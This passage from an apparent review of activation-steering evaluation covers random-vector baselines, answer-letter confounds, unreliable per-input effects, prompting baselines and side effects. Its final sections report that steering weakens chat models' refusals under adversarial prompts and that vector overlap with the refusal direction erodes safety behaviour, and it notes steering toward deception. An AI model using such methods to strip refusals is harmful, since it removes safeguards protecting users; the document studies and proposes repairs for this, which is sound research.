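All four draws that beat the steering vector had cosine similarities between 0.80 and 0.93 with it, so they are poor evidence that an unrelated direction can have the same effect.

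### How much alignment the effect needs

Luo and colleagues pooled the three families and sorted the directions into groups by their cosine with the steering vector.

| Average cosine | Change in score | Share of the vector's effect |
|---|---|---|
| −0.88 | −3.40 | −80% |
| −0.49 | −0.70 | −17% |
| 0.00 | +1.23 | 29% |
| 0.12 | +2.31 | 54% |
| 0.30 | +3.07 | 73% |
| 0.49 | +3.60 | 85% |
| 0.90 | +4.13 | 97% |
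| 1 (the vector itself) | +4.23 | 100% |

The effect rises steadily with the cosine and changes sign, so direction clearly matters. But a direction about 73 degrees from the steering vector still had 73 per cent of its effect. Beating isotropic noise shows that a vector does better than directions with a cosine near zero. It doesn't show that the vector is the model's own direction for resisting sycophancy, or even close to it.

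In a second test with a similar result, Luo and colleagues built vectors with a chosen cosine to the gradient of the score, which is the direction in which a small step raises the score fastest. Raising the cosine tenfold, from 0.02 to 0.20, increased the effect only about 2.5 times, from 1.70 to 4.27. The steering vector's cosine with the gradient was only 0.15.

The directions with a cosine around 0.3 came from the two structured families, which also differ from isotropic noise in other ways. Luo and colleagues also did this analysis after seeing the main results, and it covers one behaviour at one layer of one model. They say their most important open question is whether it transfers to other settings.

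### What passed and what failed

The preregistered test required the vector to outperform each family on both its average effect and the low end of its effects across questions, with p below 0.01 after correction for multiple comparisons.

On average effect, the vector passed against the isotropic and principal-component families but failed against the random-sign family. Four of that family's 320 draws had a larger average effect than the vector, which gives p = (4 + 1)/(320 + 1), or 0.016. With two such draws, p would have been 0.009 and the vector would have passed. On the low end, the vector failed against all three families. The seventh-smallest of its 128 effects was −1.50, so it made the model more sycophantic on a handful of questions. This failure is weak evidence against the vector, because Luo and colleagues hadn't established how often a good vector passes this part of the test.

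These controls, which used 512 items and 999 draws per family, showed that a vector can pass the whole test. A vector that steers English text into French passed in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and a vector that reduces toxicity passed in DeepSeek-V2-Lite but not in Qwen. The test assumes that, without a real effect, either sign is equally likely for each pair. None of the three passes held when this assumption was slightly relaxed.

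Luo and colleagues also tested whether the anti-sycophancy vectors make a model more truthful or just more contrary. They used 64 facts, each with one prompt in which the user is wrong and one in which the user is right, and tested two models with two scoring methods each. In all four cases the vector shifted the model towards the correct answer when the user was wrong, but in three it also shifted the model towards the wrong answer when the user was right. A vector can therefore beat random directions on a sycophancy score by making the model disagree with users whether or not they are right.

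### Results from other models

A single random direction can noticeably change generated text. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), one random direction in an OLMo model lowered the rate of story events labelled "social" by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at twice that strength. The steering vector had a much larger effect. At the higher strength, steering one way put the rate 34 points above the random direction's, and steering the opposite way put it 25 points below.

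*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) tested CAA on seven behaviours in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. CAA vectors clearly outperformed norm-matched random directions, KL-matched directions and directions built from shuffled labels. These results give broader support than a test on one layer of Qwen3-14B. However, averaging over shuffled-label directions can hide their individual effects, because directions aligned with the CAA vector cancel those opposed to it.

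Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, steered Llama to translate English into Spanish and Qwen to put verbs into the past tense. The steering vectors were 26 and 77 times as long, respectively, as the typical difference between the model's activations with and without the task. Llama responded selectively to the task's own vector, but Qwen also responded to several other structured directions of the same length.

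## Later critiques of how steering is evaluated

A steering vector can beat random vectors on a score that doesn't measure the concept. Luo and colleagues found this problem with their anti-sycophancy vectors, which usually also made models contradict users who were right. Multiple-choice questions, which many CAA studies use, have a similar but less obvious problem.

### Concepts and answer letters

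A researcher might build a vector from questions in which A means "taboo", B "normal" and C "expected". If the vector makes the model favour C, it may have moved the model towards "expected", or only towards the letter C. A comparison with random vectors can't show which, because random vectors have no particular connection with either.

In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested steering vectors by keeping each vector fixed and changing the answer options. They used NormBank, a dataset in which whether a behaviour is acceptable depends on context. For example, cooking on a boat is taboo for the engineer but expected of the chef. They built contrastive activation addition (CAA) vectors for three contrasts (taboo to normal, taboo to expected, and normal to expected) in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They added each vector just before the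 answer, at a layer about three quarters of the way through the model.

As a control, they drew five Gaussian vectors for each steering vector and rescaled them to its norm. The score was the log-probability of the target answer minus that of the answer they were steering away from. For each test pair they took δ, the change in score under the steering vector minus the change under a random vector, and computed

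D = mean(δ) / SD(δ).

They then averaged D over the five random vectors and the twelve combinations of model and contrast.

| Answer format | What the model chooses between | D | Range over the five random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A taboo, B normal, C expected | 4.94 | 4.84 to 5.06 |
| Reversed | A expected, B normal, C taboo | 0.00 | −0.17 to 0.18 |
| Direct | The words "taboo", "normal", "expected" | 5.49 | 5.23 to 5.70 |
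| Opaque | Made-up words, such as "wug" for "expected" | 4.71 | 4.46 to 4.87 |

The vector beat random noise by a huge margin in the original format, but swapping two letters removed the whole gain. A test of the original format alone would have missed this.

The vector still had an effect despite the zero. With the letters reversed, it raised the old target letter over the old starting letter by 3.19 more than the random vectors did, compared with 4.63 with the original letters. The corresponding gain for the intended meaning was 0.02. Across all five ways of reassigning the letters, the gain for the old target letter ranged from 3.00 to 4.13, while the intended meaning ranged from a loss of 0.97 to a gain of 2.18.

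The vector also doesn't control only letters, since it worked when the model answered in words. The simplest reading is that it pushes the model toward both a meaning and a letter. The two effects add up in the original format and roughly cancel in the reversed one. The opaque result supports this less strongly than the direct one, because the key defined the made-up words in the same order as the original options, so the model could have been following position.

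Gao and colleagues also found, in each model, between 4 and 16 directions that account for most of the sensitivity of the model's preference among A, B and C. The part of the CAA vector along these directions made up 15.4 per cent of the vector's squared length but retained 96.3 per cent of the letter effect, while the rest of the vector retained 1.0 per cent.

Isotropic noise is an easy baseline to beat because, on average, less than half a per cent of its squared length lies along the directions that determine the answer letter. Gao and colleagues therefore also tested random vectors confined to those directions, with the same norm as the CAA vector's component along them. These vectors disturbed the answer probabilities almost as much as that component did, but had only about 4 per cent of its effect on the letter. The CAA vector's effect therefore depended on its specific direction within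 this sensitive region, although it steered towards a letter.

In some tests, the vectors followed meaning more than letters. This happened under all five reassignments on Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of actions labelled bad, ok or good, although Gao and colleagues used different layers and a different strength there. It also happened with Qwen in their fullest NormBank test, which varied the letters, their order and their meanings separately.

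As a partial remedy, they also propose building a vector under each of the six possible letterings, averaging the six and restoring the original norm. The averaged vector followed meaning more than letters in three of the four models, with Mistral the exception. Its gain on the usual test, which uses the original format, fell from 4.62 to 1.26, even though its gain with direct answers rose from 2.85 to 3.91.

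Steering can also affect a model's multiple-choice answers and its written responses differently. Gao and colleagues applied published CAA vectors to two Llama-2 chat models and had three language models rate 918 written responses from 0 to 10. The ratings agreed closely with human scores on a sample of 180. The refusal vector strongly raised the multiple-choice score in both models, but the rating for refusal in written responses changed by −0.13 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.54 to 0.18. The sycophancy vector slightly lowered its multiple-choice score but raised the rating for written sycophancy by 1.11 points. Only the hallucination vector raised both the multiple-choice score and the written rating. The two kinds of test used different steering strengths, so the direction of each change is more informative than its size.

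### Inputs that move the wrong way

Even when a score is valid, averaging it can hide the inputs on which steering fails. If a vector raises the score by 3 on half the inputs and lowers it by 1 on the rest, the average change is +1, which may be larger than any random vector produces.

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), Tan, Chanin and colleagues warned that spurious biases explain part of a vector's effect on individual inputs, and that for several concepts, reasonable changes to the prompt make steering fail. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues measured the failures on Llama-2-7B-chat. They built CAA vectors for 36 multiple-choice datasets, using 250 examples for each vector, and tested them on 500 others.

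About a third of all inputs moved in the wrong direction, ranging from 3 per cent in the best dataset to 50 per cent in the worst. A vector unrelated to the behaviour, with no general tendency to favour either answer, would also move about half the inputs the wrong way. For the worst datasets, then, knowing that a vector is related to the behaviour barely helps a user predict its effect on a given question.

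Braun and colleagues also built the vectors from seven styles of prompt, with and without instructions or worked examples. All seven styles worked about equally well on average, but the cosine similarities between vectors built from the same examples ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Some of the low values may come from datasets where no vector worked well. Still, finding one effective direction gives little reason to think it is the only one.

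### Predicting which behaviours will steer

In the same experiments, steering was stronger and more reliable when the individual activation differences pointed in similar directions. It was also better when the positive and negative examples separated cleanly along the steering direction. Braun and colleagues measured this separation with the index

d′ = (distance between the two means) / (spread within each group).

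Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found no relationship between separation and steering success. They built vectors for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, including personality traits, writing styles and impressions of public figures. Each vector came from 200 examples, half meant to show the behaviour and half meant to show its opposite or a neutral response. Across the 50 behaviours, the correlation was −0.045 (p = 0.756).

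The two results may be compatible. Bas and Novak describe their measure as a difference in average activations in one place and as a difference in trait scores in another, and they don't divide by the spread in either description. Two groups whose means are 10 apart with a spread of 10 have a d′ of 1, while groups only 2 apart with a spread of 0.5 have a d′ of 4, so the raw distance can rank behaviours in the opposite order from d′. Also, with 50 behaviours, the 95 per cent interval for the correlation runs from about −0.32 to 0.24, which excludes a strong relationship with their measure but not a weak one.

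### Results that don't carry over to other models

The anger vector's failure on Llama-1-13B is one of many such failures in steering. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested three other steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Many models showed no improvement, and some got worse, even after a search for better settings.

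One of the methods, DoLa, favours tokens whose probability rises between an earlier layer and the last one, rather than adding a vector. It is based on the theory that factual knowledge emerges in late layers. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, DoLa raised the score for preferring true answers from 0.41 to 0.52 in the first Llama 7B model. In Llama 2 7B the score rose only from 0.43 to 0.44, and in Qwen 2 72B it fell from 0.63 to 0.46. Da Silva and colleagues found a likely reason. In the models they inspected, correct and incorrect answers began to gain probability at the same layer, so comparing layers does little to separate them.

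DoLa originally reported a result of 0.64 for Llama 7B. It treated unnormalised scores as log-probabilities, which can raise or lower an answer's score because of its length. Correcting this removed about half of the gain.

The other two methods are closer to ActAdd. Function vectors add a summary of a task to the residual stream, while task vectors replace the stream with such a summary. Their performance also varied widely between models. These results don't test ActAdd or CAA directly, but they are a good reason to distrust any steering result or control from a single model.

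### Stronger baselines

In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) proposed that evaluations of steering should use contexts close to real use, account for the model's likelihoods, compare behaviours on a common scale and include explicit baselines. When they applied their own version of these standards, CAA did worse than earlier work had reported. They acknowledged that their test didn't cover the whole next-token distribution, and that it scored Llama 2 on continuations written by GPT-4, which Llama 2 might never produce.

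Prompting is a more demanding baseline for steering than random vectors, because a user who can get a behaviour by asking for it has little need of a steering vector. Bas and Novak compared prompting with steering on Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4.1 rated how strongly each response showed the behaviour, from 0 to 100.

| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
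| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak argue that steering amplifies dispositions the model already has but can't supply the knowledge needed to imitate Marie Curie. The results fit this explanation and show that steering is useful in a narrow range of cases. For hallucination, the vector outscored the prompt by more than 60 points.

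Steered responses averaged 44.0 for relevance to the question, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two prompted models. They averaged 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 88 for the prompted models. These averages cover all trials, and coherence fell steadily as the steering coefficient rose, so they may overstate the damage at a well-chosen coefficient. Testing a random vector with the same norm would show how much of the loss comes from adding any vector that large.

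### Direction, length and fluency

Changing an ordinary steering coefficient alters both the direction and the length of an activation. Aparin and Gaintseva separated these changes by rotating each activation to a chosen cosine similarity with a concept direction, then varying the length of the steered activation. The random-vector control instead matches the length of the added vector.

At a cosine of 0.7, making the activation 20 per cent longer reduced perplexity by a factor of about 1.8. Scores for the concept, such as positive sentiment, stayed within about 2.5 points across the lengths they tried. At a fixed angle, length therefore affected fluency much more than the intended concept. They suggest, only as a hypothesis, that a longer activation has room for more information besides the concept. This fits poorly with layer normalisation, which discards the length whenever a layer reads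 the residual stream.

In another test they fixed both the length and the cosine with the concept direction, then turned the rest of the activation towards other directions. Perplexity rose in nearly every case, least with random directions and most with principal components. Edits that are equally strong by the usual geometric measures can therefore harm the text by different amounts. A researcher who uses isotropic noise to estimate the side effects of steering will probably underestimate them.

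### Side effects on related behaviour

Steering can damage more than fluency. Goyal and Daumé III (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, distinguish three things that a vector should preserve. The first is general ability, such as fluent writing and arithmetic. The second is behaviour closely related to the target. For example, a vector that stops a model refusing harmless questions should leave its refusals of harmful ones intact. The third is the same related behaviour under unusual or adversarial prompts. None of the twelve earlier methods and benchmarks they surveyed included a test of the third, and ActAdd's evaluation had covered only coherence.

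In tests of five steering methods on four chat models with up to 8 billion parameters, most of the methods made the models answer more harmless questions. In Llama-3.2-3B, a simple difference of averages raised the rate from 68 per cent to about 100. The models mostly kept their general ability and their refusals of plainly harmful requests. But all four refused less reliably under adversarial prompts, even when the training examples for the vectors included refusals worth keeping. Goyal and Daumé III saw a similar pattern when they steered models to rely on the text in the prompt over memorised knowledge. The models used relevant text better, but irrelevant text misled them more easily.

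Vectors for apparently unrelated behaviours can also weaken a chat model's refusals. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, found that in five of six models the size of this effect closely tracked the vector's overlap with the refusal direction, which separates harmful requests from harmless ones in the model's activations. Li and Kasneci (2026), both members of that team, partly answer this criticism in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* They report that the harmful part of a vector is largely separable from the useful part, and that removing the harmful part in three models restored most of the lost refusals while preserving the intended effect. If that holds more widely, weakened refusals are a defect that researchers can measure and repair in individual vectors, not an unavoidable result of steering.
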